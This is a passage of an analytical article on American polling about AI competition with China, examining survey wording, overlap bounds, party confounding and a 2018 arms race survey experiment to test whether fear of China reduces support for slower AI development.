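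The contrast between the two ratings may be weaker than RAND suggests. Its description of the chart mentions a slight rise in concern with familiarity, so "no more worried" probably means that the rise was too small to tell from chance. RAND doesn't give the size of either slope. Suppose that each extra point of familiarity added 0.15 points to importance and 0.07 to concern, each with a margin of error of 0.08 (invented figures). Only the first would clearly differ from zero. But if the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.08 would have a margin of

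√(0.08² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.11,

so the data wouldn't show that familiarity affects the two ratings differently. Since the same people gave both ratings, the real margin could be smaller. RAND could settle this by subtracting each person's concern rating from their importance rating and testing whether the difference grows with familiarity.

Concern could come from fear of AI even if it doesn't change with familiarity. People who have never used a chatbot can be just as afraid of powerful AI as people who use one daily. Learning about AI might also alarm some people and reassure others, leaving average concern unchanged.

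RAND did not control for party, which could also hide a link between familiarity with AI and worry. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats no longer agree about the threat from China. If Democrats are more familiar with AI than Republicans of the same age and education but worry less about China, RAND's results would not show the link even if it were real.

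The Reagan Institute's 2026 survey allows a more direct test, because it asked about AI alongside ten other concerns about China.

| Concern about China | Total concerned | Extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Its role in the flow of fentanyl | 82% | 52% |
| Its government's ability to spy on American citizens | 81% | 53% |
| Its government buying land in the US | 80% | 55% |
| Technology theft and unfair trade | 79% | 46% |
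| Censorship and surveillance within China | 76% | 37% |
| Developing more advanced AI than the US | 75% | 45% |
| Its military build-up | 75% | 39% |
| Influence on American universities and research | 75% | 41% |
| Human rights violations | 74% | 42% |
| Attempting to take Taiwan by force | 74% | 43% |
| Becoming the world's biggest economy | 71% | 39% |

Chinese AI ranks in the middle of this list, which suggests that Americans have no special fear of it. With about 627 respondents, each total has a margin of error of around 3.4 points, so AI is hard to distinguish from most of the other concerns. Concern has also fallen by similar amounts since June 2025 on the three questions that kept the same wording, by 3 points for AI, 4 for the economy and 5 for human rights.

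These results support RAND's conclusion, but they could also come from the way people answer lists. Someone who has already called several things about China concerning may keep giving the same answer without much thought. Better evidence would be a crosstab showing how many of the people unconcerned about China's economy and military were concerned about its AI.

A split-ballot poll could better separate concern about China from concern about AI. It would ask how concerned people would be if a country became the world leader in a technology. Half the respondents would be asked about China and half about Japan, and within each half, some would be asked about AI and others about batteries. If the concern is about China, it should also be high for Chinese batteries. If it is about AI, people should also worry about Japanese AI. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on each main comparison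 would be about 4.4 percentage points.

General hostility to China may be weakening. If it is, and RAND is right, concern about Chinese AI should have fallen as well. In the Reagan Institute's November 2025 survey, 48 percent named China as the greatest threat to the United States. A year later the figure was 36 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*. But respondents could name only one country, and the share naming Iran rose from 3 to 13 percent in a year when the United States was fighting it. Some of the people who now name Iran may fear China as much as before but rank it second.

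### Expecting an attack

Gallup asked how likely foreign governments were to use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades. Forty-three percent of respondents said very likely and 44 percent said somewhat likely. The question doesn't measure fear of China, because respondents could have had Russia, Iran or North Korea in mind. Another question in the same survey, about AI weapons, also asked about other nations in general, but Axios put China in its headline about it.

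"Attack" is also vague. National Security Action's *Voters Increasingly View Technology and Cybersecurity as Pressing National Security Issues* (2025) describes six online focus groups in which people from both parties counted hacking, surveillance and online scams as threats to national security. Focus groups are too small to give percentages, but these suggest that many people who expect an "attack" are thinking of something like a hacked bank rather than a military attack. If so, 87 percent may be low, because hackers working for governments already use AI.

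A poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 76 percent of registered voters thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States (MacKenzie, *Poll*). That is 11 points lower than Gallup's figure, even though the question seems broader, since anyone who expects a foreign government to attack should also expect a foreign actor to do harm. The difference must be due to the samples, the answer options or Gallup's 20-year horizon.

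Vigers and Lall note that the expectation of attacks is broadly shared across demographic groups. If men and women, or Republicans and Democrats, are about equally likely to expect attacks, the expectation can't explain why they disagree about other issues.

A question from the Reagan Institute's November 2025 survey comes closer to measuring fear of China's military use of AI. Asked about trade policy for computer chips, 55 percent prioritized preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, and 36 percent prioritized letting American companies sell their technology abroad. But many people seem willing to compromise. In June 2026, 48 percent supported and 44 percent opposed a deal that would ease limits on selling China technology with possible military uses in return for rare earth minerals and purchases of American farm products. That question didn't mention AI, so the two results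 don't show that opinion changed.

### Data, trust and the apps people use

The fear that Chinese apps collect data has a basis in Chinese law, which gives the government broad authority to obtain data from companies, CBS News reported after DeepSeek's release. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that the app sends Americans' data to China. NASA, the US Navy and the state of Texas were among the first to restrict the app, according to NBC DFW.

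The Reagan Institute's 81 percent figure is only an approximate measure of fear of Chinese AI, because a respondent worried about Chinese spying may be thinking of balloons or hacked telephone networks and have no view about chatbots.

*The AI Trust Report* from Morning Consult (Laughlin, 2026) rates individual companies by the share of American adults who trusted each brand "to do the right thing" in March and April. The last column below leaves out people with no opinion.

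| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | 45% |

More than a year after DeepSeek topped the app charts, two-thirds of Americans had no opinion of it. The rest were evenly split between favorable and unfavorable views, a worse rating than Google's or OpenAI's but about the same as that of Elon Musk's xAI. If Americans distrusted Chinese AI companies as much as they say they worry about China, DeepSeek's rating should have been far lower.

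However, the question didn't mention that DeepSeek is Chinese, and some respondents may not have known. A pollster could describe it as "DeepSeek, a Chinese company" to half the sample and compare the ratings. Public First did ask about trust by country in 2026. The Next Web reports that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust across the 15 countries, but gives no separate figure for Americans.

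RAND points out that many Americans use Chinese technology despite their worries. It cites DeepSeek's success in the app stores and the third of adults who said in 2024 that they used TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. This might suggest that the worries aren't serious.

The totals don't show that the same people are worried and use the apps. The *overlap bound*, meaning the smallest and largest share of people who can fit two descriptions at once, is very wide here. If 72 percent of adults are concerned about Chinese leadership and 33 percent use TikTok, at least

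72 + 33 − 100 = 5 percent

must do both, and at most 33 percent can. TikTok's users could include most of the people who aren't worried about China. A place at the top of a download chart says even less, because it ranks new installations over a short period. It gives no number of users and doesn't show how many people opened the app twice.

People can also consistently fear a Chinese lead and use a Chinese app, since one person's choice of chatbot has practically no effect on which country wins. Using the app conflicts more with fears about data, because users expose themselves to the risk they describe. If many users in a survey said they worried about their data, that would show that price or convenience outweighs the worry, but they might still support a ban that applied to everyone.

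People also use American AI that they don't trust. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) fell from about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. A gap between trust and use is therefore normal for AI and is weak evidence about attitudes to China.

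Some people use Chinese AI without choosing to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Those companies' customers often can't know which model they are using. Because a company can run such a model itself, using it doesn't necessarily send data to China. Business adoption is good evidence of what companies want from a model, but not of whether the public fears Chinese AI.

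### Fear that rivalry will end in conflict

In National Security Action's poll, 70 percent of respondents were more concerned about tensions escalating into direct conflict than about the United States failing to stand up to China. In 2023 the split was 58 to 42, according to the group's *American Public Opinion on U.S.-China Policy*. If the wording stayed the same, the share more concerned about escalation rose by 12 points in two years. The group opposes Trump's foreign policy, and its question pairs a frightening outcome with a fairly abstract one, which probably raised the figure.

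In the Reagan Institute's 2026 survey, however, only 12 percent said Trump's policy toward China was too tough, while 44 percent said it was about right and 33 percent said it wasn't tough enough. This is compatible with dreading a war, because people can believe that firmness prevents one. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, by Kafura, Jin and colleagues, found a similar combination in 2025. Most Americans saw China's rise as a critical threat but were cautious about direct military involvement.

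The answers people can choose from also affect how hostile they seem. The Reagan Institute's November 2025 survey had people call China either an ally or an enemy. 76 percent called it an enemy, though more than half of those people chose the milder "something of an enemy". National Security Action's *Americans View China as an Economic Competitor* (2025) reports that people in its focus groups mostly saw China as an economic rival, which wasn't an option in the Reagan survey.

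None of these questions is about whether competition over AI could itself lead to war. People who fear such a war might want an agreement with China, but a poll that reports only how many people see Chinese AI as a threat counts them together with people who fear a Chinese lead.

### Asking about each fear separately

A pollster can avoid this by naming both China and AI each time and putting the fears in one list:

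> How concerned are you, if at all, about each of the following?
>
> China developing more capable AI than the United States / The Chinese government using AI to attack computer systems in the United States / Chinese AI apps giving Americans' personal data to the Chinese government / Competition over AI leading to a war between the United States and China / An American company losing control of a powerful AI system

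The items should appear in random order, with answers from "extremely concerned" to "not at all concerned" and a "not sure" option. The item about an American company lets researchers estimate how much of the apparent fear of China is fear of AI regardless of who builds it.

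## Testing whether these beliefs go with support for slower development

The direct way to test the political claim is to compare willingness to slow development among people with different views on who leads, how important leading is, or how great the threat is. Several pollsters have collected the necessary data, but their reports mostly give overall results and breakdowns by party. The overall results are more useful for this test than they first appear, while the party breakdowns are less useful than they seem.

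### How many people would accept slower development

In their 2025 survey, Gallup and SCSP asked adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Nine percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure.

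Each answer states its tradeoff, which makes this question a better measure than one about safety rules alone. But the wording probably raised the 80 percent in two ways. "Maintaining" rules implies that they already exist, and people tend to accept keeping a rule more readily than adding one. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about leaked medical records would choose the same answer as someone who wants AI companies to slow down. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

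Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Respondents also chose among four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down, for a total of 77 percent. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

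Support was lower in the Politico Poll, which questioned more than 2,000 adults earlier that month. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent agreed that AI is now so advanced that development should pause. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 77 percent, because a pause is more drastic than a slowdown. The closest Quinnipiac answer is "stop", at 30 percent. Some of the 48 percent might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered it, but the only alternative Landymore mentions is to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

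The Politico Poll also came closest to asking about the political claim itself. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), a short summary of the results, reports that 63 percent of respondents see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents are "split" over whether it is acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Neither Goddard nor Landymore gives the size of the split, so that figure would have to come from Politico's own tables. The totals still show that fear of AI does not always lead to support for a pause. Since 48 percent want a pause, at least 15 percent of adults see the danger but don't want one.

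In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The question didn't mention a policy or any tradeoff. A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job but thinks he can do nothing to control the technology. Someone with that outlook could easily answer "too fast" and have no opinion on rules. The result is therefore only a rough substitute for a measure of willingness to slow AI development.

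### What the totals can establish

When two views are both very common, many people must hold both. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent chose the safety rules. The overlap bound for the two views therefore starts at

79 + 80 − 100 = 59 percent

of adults. Since 59 ÷ 79 ≈ 0.75, at least three quarters of the people who call leadership important would keep the rules even if development slowed.

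This calculation needs both figures to describe the same population. Vigers and Lall report both as shares of American adults, but they don't say whether every respondent was asked both questions. If Gallup put the questions to different random halves of the sample, the bound would still hold for the population, though with more sampling error, because each half represents all adults. The bound would fail if Gallup asked one of the questions only of people who gave a certain answer earlier, such as that they had heard a lot about AI. The questionnaire would show who was asked each question. Sampling error matters less. If both totals were 2 points too high, the minimum would fall to 55 percent of adults, or 71 percent of those who call leadership important.

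The same method gives a much weaker result for perceived lead, because far fewer people hold the belief. Only 22 percent told Gallup that the United States was falling behind. At least 22 + 80 − 100 = 2 percent of adults must both hold that view and support the rules, which is 9 percent of those who hold it. All of them could support the rules, so support in this group could be anywhere from 9 to 100 percent. Opposition is more tightly limited, because only 9 percent of adults chose speed. Even if all of those adults thought the country was falling behind, they would make up 9 ÷ 22 = 41 percent of the group.

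Analysts can also combine two polls if both represent the same population and opinion changed little between them. The table adds three bounds based on Quinnipiac's question about independent standards. One uses the 69 percent who called staying ahead of China important in the same survey, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Another uses the 36 percent who called China more advanced in the Pew Research Center (2026) survey, and the third uses the 45 percent who told the Reagan Institute they were extremely concerned about China developing more advanced AI.

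| Belief | Share of adults | Support for rules or standards | Least possible support among holders | Most possible opposition among holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading is important (Gallup) | 79% | 80% | 75% | 11% |
| US is falling behind (Gallup) | 22% | 80% | 9% | 41% |
| US is moving ahead (Gallup) | 12% | 80% | 0% | 75% |
| Staying ahead of China is important (Quinnipiac) | 69% | 86% | 80% | 13% |
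| China is more advanced (Pew, with Quinnipiac) | 36% | 86% | 61% | 25% |
| Extremely concerned about Chinese AI (Reagan Institute, with Quinnipiac) | 45% | 86% | 69% | 20% |

If the totals are right, most people who think China is ahead support independent standards even if the standards slow development somewhat, and no more than a quarter oppose the standards. This conclusion relies on Pew's figure for the share who think China is ahead. With Public First's figure of 24 percent, the minimum support in this group falls to 42 percent and the maximum opposition rises to 38 percent. The conclusion also assumes that people's summer answers had not changed by late September, after weeks of argument about a slowdown.

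The bounds disprove the strongest form of the political claim, that people who care about leading or fear Chinese AI will refuse safety rules that slow development. They can't test the weaker claim that such people are less likely than others to accept the rules. In Gallup's survey, support for the rules must lie between 75 and 100 percent among people who call leadership important and between 5 and 100 percent among everyone else, so either group could be more supportive.

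These totals also don't show whether people who name China support stronger measures. With 48 percent in favor of a pause and 36 percent naming China, anywhere from none to all of the people who name China could want the pause. A politician has good grounds to say that voters worried about China will accept safety standards, but these totals provide no basis for saying that they will accept a halt.

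Swartz draws a similar conclusion from Change Research's polls of registered voters, but on weaker evidence. In March 2025, majorities of 2,299 voters supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities at once, but doesn't give the size of the majorities in the text. Two majorities of 51 percent could have only 2 percent of voters in common. Gallup found much larger majorities, which establish that most adults hold both priorities.

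The same article reports that most of the 2,702 voters in Change Research's April 2026 survey chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This is direct evidence of which priority voters choose when a question makes them pick one. But this result doesn't show how the people who most wanted to keep the lead answered, and they are the group the political claim is about.

### Differences between the parties

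Pew Research Center (2026) found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to name China as the leader in AI (43 to 30 percent) and less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 to 54 percent). According to Labow, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

These figures can support opposite conclusions. The party that more often says China is ahead is also more worried about speed, which counts against the political claim. But the party that cares more about leading is less worried about speed, which counts in the claim's favor. Goddard's headline, which says that fears of China "drive" polarization over AI rules, follows the second argument. The summary beneath it says that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead, but offers no evidence that this priority is why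 they differ from other voters on regulation.

The party difference also varies a lot between questions. In the Politico Poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump's. But a late-spring survey by YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Fox News found a similarly small difference in May on whether protecting the public interest should come first.

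In a survey published in March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the greater risk came from limited regulation of AI companies or from strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the greater risk, 33 percent said strict regulation was, and 23 percent weren't sure.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
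|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Development should pause | Landymore, September 2026 (Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Keep safety rules even if slower | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Public interest comes first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
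| Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 42% | 48% | −6 |

Chance alone could explain the reversal in the last row, since with about 350 voters from each party, the difference would have a margin of error of more than 7 points. AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the difference in the first row has a margin of √(4.3² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.4 points, which is too small for chance alone to explain that difference.

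The AP-NORC and YouGov questions are nearly the same, and so are their totals, at 64 and 65 percent. Yet the difference between the parties was more than four times as large in September. Part of this may come from how the pollsters define a party. AP-NORC counts people who lean toward a party as members, while YouGov reports independents separately. But if leaners made up a third of AP-NORC's Republicans, the share of leaners saying "too fast" would have to be as low as about 30 percent to explain the whole drop among Republicans from 66 to 54 percent. Among YouGov's independents, 59 percent said "too fast."

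The two largest differences in the table come from September 2026, the month Trump rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown. Some Republicans may have changed their answers to agree with him, and some Democrats may have changed theirs to disagree. The surveys used different panels and answer options, so they don't prove this, but a pollster could find out by repeating YouGov's question now.

If people take their views from party leaders, party is a *confounder*, a third factor that affects two beliefs and makes them look directly linked. A Republican who trusts Trump may adopt his views on both winning the race and the dangers of AI. In a poll, this person would say that leading is important and oppose slower development, even if the first view had not led to the second.

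Party totals can't show whether individuals who say China is ahead are more or less likely to say "too fast." The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans. In both scenarios, 40 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans say China is ahead, and the shares saying "too fast" match AP-NORC's results by party.

| Group | Number | "Too fast" if the beliefs are unrelated within each party | "Too fast" if people who put China ahead are less worried |
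|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who put China ahead | 400 | 76% | 70% |
| Other Democrats | 600 | 76% | 80% |
| Republicans who put China ahead | 300 | 54% | 40% |
| Other Republicans | 700 | 54% | 60% |
| **All Democrats** | 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
| **All Republicans** | 1,000 | 54% | 54% |
| **Everyone who puts China ahead** | 700 | 67% | 57% |
| **Everyone else** | 1,300 | 64% | 69% |

The party totals alone aren't enough to tell the scenarios apart. In the last column, the party with more people who put China ahead is the more worried one, but within each party, those people are less likely to say "too fast", as the political claim predicts. Other invented figures with the same party totals would give the opposite result.

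The scenario in which the beliefs are unrelated also shows how party can create a false link in an ordinary crosstab. In that scenario, people who put China ahead are 3 points more likely to say "too fast", only because more of them are Democrats. The false link is larger for the importance of leading, and it favors the political claim. With Pew's party figures for importance, AP-NORC's for speed and two parties of equal size, 62.5 percent of the people who call leadership highly important would say "too fast", against 67 percent of everyone else, even with no link inside either party. Party is therefore the first explanation to suspect for a difference of 4 or 5 points in a real crosstab, but a difference of 15 or 20 points would need some other explanation.

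Age and sex can create a misleading link in the same way. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to favor careful development, while men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and older were more likely to favor speed. A majority of every group chose the careful approach. Ortutay and Sanders also found more concern about speed among people under 30 than among those 60 and older. In Pew's survey, men and older adults gave leadership the highest importance ratings, so a crosstab could show a link between seeing leadership as important and favoring speed that reflects age or sex more than any reasoning about China.

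Balara's results can't show such reasoning directly either. Two in 10 voters chose the alternative to careful development, which was rapid advancement *to stay ahead of countries like China*. A voter who wanted faster medical research and had no interest in China had to choose the same answer as a voter who wanted to win the race.

### Evidence from the same respondents

Vigers and Lall publish one comparison between a belief about AI and support for safety rules, but the belief is trust in AI rather than who leads the race. Among people who wanted to keep the safety rules, 30 percent trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56 percent of people who preferred speed. The share supporting the rules among people who trust AI is more useful than these figures, which make the link look strong.

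The totals also allow a comparison between people who trusted AI and everyone else. Thirty-one percent of all adults trusted AI. Supporters of the rules who trusted it made up 0.80 × 30 = 24 percent of adults, and supporters of speed who trusted it made up 0.09 × 56 ≈ 5 percent. So among people who trusted AI, 24 ÷ 31 = 77 percent wanted to keep the rules and 5 ÷ 31 = 16 percent preferred speed. Among everyone else, about 81 percent wanted to keep the rules and 6 percent preferred speed. People who trusted AI were more than twice as likely to prefer speed, but most of them still supported the rules.

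A crosstab for beliefs about China could easily have the same pattern. If a poll found that half of the people who want to develop AI as fast as possible think the United States is falling behind, those people would be only 4.5 percent of adults, or about a fifth of everyone who thinks the country is falling behind. The result would not confirm the political claim, though it would sound as if it did.

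A more ambitious analysis uses a *regression*, which estimates how people's answers differ with one trait when their other measured traits are the same. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a nationally representative American survey from 2023. They examined support for slowing AI development ("soft regulation") and for banning advanced AI ("strong regulation"). People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support both. People who had more trust in AI companies and in the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

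The study's research questions concern risk, trust and policy preferences, not beliefs about China, so the findings do not test the political claim. But they do show that a proper test has to account for general fear of AI. Otherwise, perceived threat could appear to increase willingness to slow development, even if fear of China in particular reduces it.

The link with trust in government may not have lasted. Bullock and colleagues used data from the Biden presidency, when many Democrats trusted the administration. By September 2026, only 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Labow, and Democrats were still more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI development. So many people who want rules may now distrust the government that would write them.

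At least five existing surveys could supply a better test, because each asked about a belief and an outcome.

| Survey | Belief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Whether the US is moving ahead or falling behind; importance of leading; likelihood of a foreign attack with AI | Keeping rules even if development slows |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Importance of staying ahead of China | Independent standards even if slower; four options on pace |
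| Politico Poll, September 2026 | Priority given to keeping a lead | A pause; slowing down and perhaps falling behind |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Importance of competing with other countries | "Too fast" |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Support for keeping the lead and slowing China | Stricter rules even if companies become less competitive |

Gallup's survey is the most promising because it covers all three beliefs, at least roughly, and its outcome question states a tradeoff. Gallup repeated the study with SCSP in 2026, and an analyst should check whether the new questionnaire kept the choice between rules and speed. Change Research offers its full crosstabs to registered users of its data portal, and AP-NORC lets people download data from its polls, so outsiders may be able to run those two tests without waiting for the pollster.

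These surveys are weakest on perceived lead. Gallup's question compares the United States with all other countries and asks about direction, and the accounts of the other four surveys mention no question about which country is ahead. Pew's June 2026 survey asked more than 3,000 respondents about both perceived lead and its importance. If the unreleased part of the questionnaire includes a question about the pace of development or about regulation, Pew's survey would be the best dataset for this purpose.

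Claims Journal's article calls it "unclear" how respondents rank competition with China against safety. A crosstab of Quinnipiac's data would show whether the 69 percent who care about staying ahead of China chose "stop" or "slow down" less often than everyone else, though it wouldn't give a ranking. From the totals alone, the share of that 69 percent who chose "stop" or "slow down" could be anywhere from 67 percent (46 ÷ 69) to 100 percent.

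### Running the test

An analyst should first calculate the percentage who support slower development among people who hold each belief, then repeat the calculation separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If support differs by belief overall but not within each party, the overall difference is probably due to party.

These smaller groups make the test less precise. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition highly. After allowing for weighting, the difference between their share answering "too fast" and everyone else's would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Among Republicans alone, the margin would be about 9 points if they divided evenly on competition, so a real difference of 7 points could go undetected.

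A regression recovers much of that precision by estimating one average difference within the parties. It can also include the other likely confounders. In its simplest form the model is

support = a + b₁ × lead + b₂ × importance + b₃ × threat + controls,

where *support* is 1 for people who accept slower development and 0 for everyone else. *Lead*, *importance* and *threat* are 1 for people who put China ahead, call American leadership highly important or are very worried about Chinese AI. The controls are party, age, sex, education and general fear of AI. If b₁ were −0.08, people who put China ahead would be 8 percentage points less likely to accept slower development than otherwise similar people who don't. The political claim predicts that b₁, b₂ and b₃ are all negative.

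Respondents who are unsure which country leads need their own category. They made up a third of the sample in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, and dropping them would limit the test to people confident enough to name a country. Grouping them with people who think the United States is ahead would be worse. People with no view on the race may also have no view on regulation, in which case they would lower that group's measured support and could hide a real difference.

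The analyst should also test the beliefs in combination, because the claim applies best to people who both think China is ahead and care about leading. Adding *lead* × *importance* to the model shows whether people who hold both beliefs support slower development less than the separate effects of each belief would predict. In Gallup's survey, about 17 percent of respondents would hold both beliefs if the two were unrelated (0.22 × 0.79), which is enough for a rough estimate from a large sample. Lower support in that group would be the best evidence yet for the political claim, although only an experiment could show that the beliefs caused the opposition.

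## Testing whether changing the beliefs changes support

Suppose a poll showed that people who think China is ahead are 10 percentage points less likely to accept slower AI development, even within each party. The belief might have caused the difference. Or people who already disliked regulation might have come to think China is ahead because politicians they agree with keep warning about it. Something the poll didn't measure, such as how much television news people watch, might also have influenced both views. A regression can't adjust for an unmeasured factor or show whether the belief about China came before the dislike of regulation.

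A *survey experiment* avoids these problems by giving random groups of respondents different information or arguments and comparing their answers. Random assignment gives the groups similar shares of Democrats, television viewers and people who fear AI, apart from sampling error. If people who read that China is ahead support slower development less than the others do, the text caused the difference. But it may have done so without changing their belief about who leads, for instance by frightening them.

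### The arms race experiment

The experiment closest to the political claim was part of Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 adults. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A random quarter, the control group, read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles, which the Center for the Governance of AI reproduces in *Appendix B*.

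The "stay ahead" article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to keep American capabilities ahead of China's. It also quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official wrote that China was on a path to "getting there first".

The risk-of-war article said both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common humanity article opened the same way but ended with physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and his hope that researchers could manage it well and create AI for the good of the world.

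Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Common safety standards were one of the examples of cooperation, so the cooperation statement comes closer to measuring willingness to slow development.

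| Article | People | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating | Disagree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The Center for the Governance of AI reports that only the risk-of-war article had an effect, lowering agreement with military investment "by 27%". This can't be a drop of either 27 percentage points or 27 percent in the share who agreed, because that share fell by only 3 points from 49 percent. A 27 percent drop would have taken it to 36 percent.

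The figure does fit a relative fall in the average score. The researchers scored the answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". If everyone who answered "I don't know" gets the overall average, the control group scores 0.614 and the risk-of-war group 0.446:

(0.614 − 0.446) ÷ 0.614 ≈ 0.27.

The article therefore lowered average support by about 0.17 on a scale spanning four points. The percentage sounds larger because the control group's average was close to zero. If the researchers had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the fall would have been about 5 percent. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe say the article "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description. Strong agreement fell from 23 to 18 percent, and total disagreement rose from 14 to 20 percent.

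Even this effect is uncertain, because the change is only just outside its margin of error, which is about 0.14 before weighting. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would fall outside its margin is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent. The common humanity article had no effect, which is odd because it shared most of its text with the article that did. The difference may be due to the quotations, since Musk's blamed competition between countries while Hawking's was about AI in general and ended hopefully, or it may be due to chance.

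The "stay ahead" article tests the political claim most directly. If that claim is right, its readers should have become more willing to invest and less willing to cooperate. Agreement with cooperating fell by about 3 points, but agreement with investing also fell, by nearly 2. Each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the article could have raised support for investment by as much as 5 points or lowered it by as much as 8. The experiment rules out a large effect on investment, but not one of a few points.

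Several features of the survey could also have hidden real effects. The control group had already read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only what each article added to that. The researchers did not ask afterwards whether readers of the "stay ahead" article now thought China was winning. In addition, 766 of the 2,000 respondents rated the problem of a US–China arms race, and its description contained almost the same sentences about loss of control and nuclear escalation as the risk-of-war article. If the survey followed the order in the appendix, more than a third of the sample had read most of that article before the experiment began.

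The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that 12 to 14 percent of each group answered "I don't know" about investing, with no sign that the articles affected this. People sometimes react to a difficult text by refusing to answer, which makes it hard to compare the remaining respondents across groups.

#### Competing and cooperating at once

The clearest result was that people's support for investing was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating. The correlation between the two was −0.05, where −1 would mean that more support for investing always came with less support for cooperating. It was strongest among people who had read the risk-of-war article, but still very weak at −0.12.

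Most respondents therefore did not treat competition and cooperation as alternatives, although each statement mentioned a cost to the other goal. Part of the reason may be that some people agree with almost any statement, which pushes the correlation upward and could hide a modest negative link. The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation favored investment too. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, because it would be close to 48 percent, the share of all respondents who favored investment, if the two views were unrelated. Recalculating the overlap from the data would be safer than quoting the reported figure.

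#### What has changed since 2018

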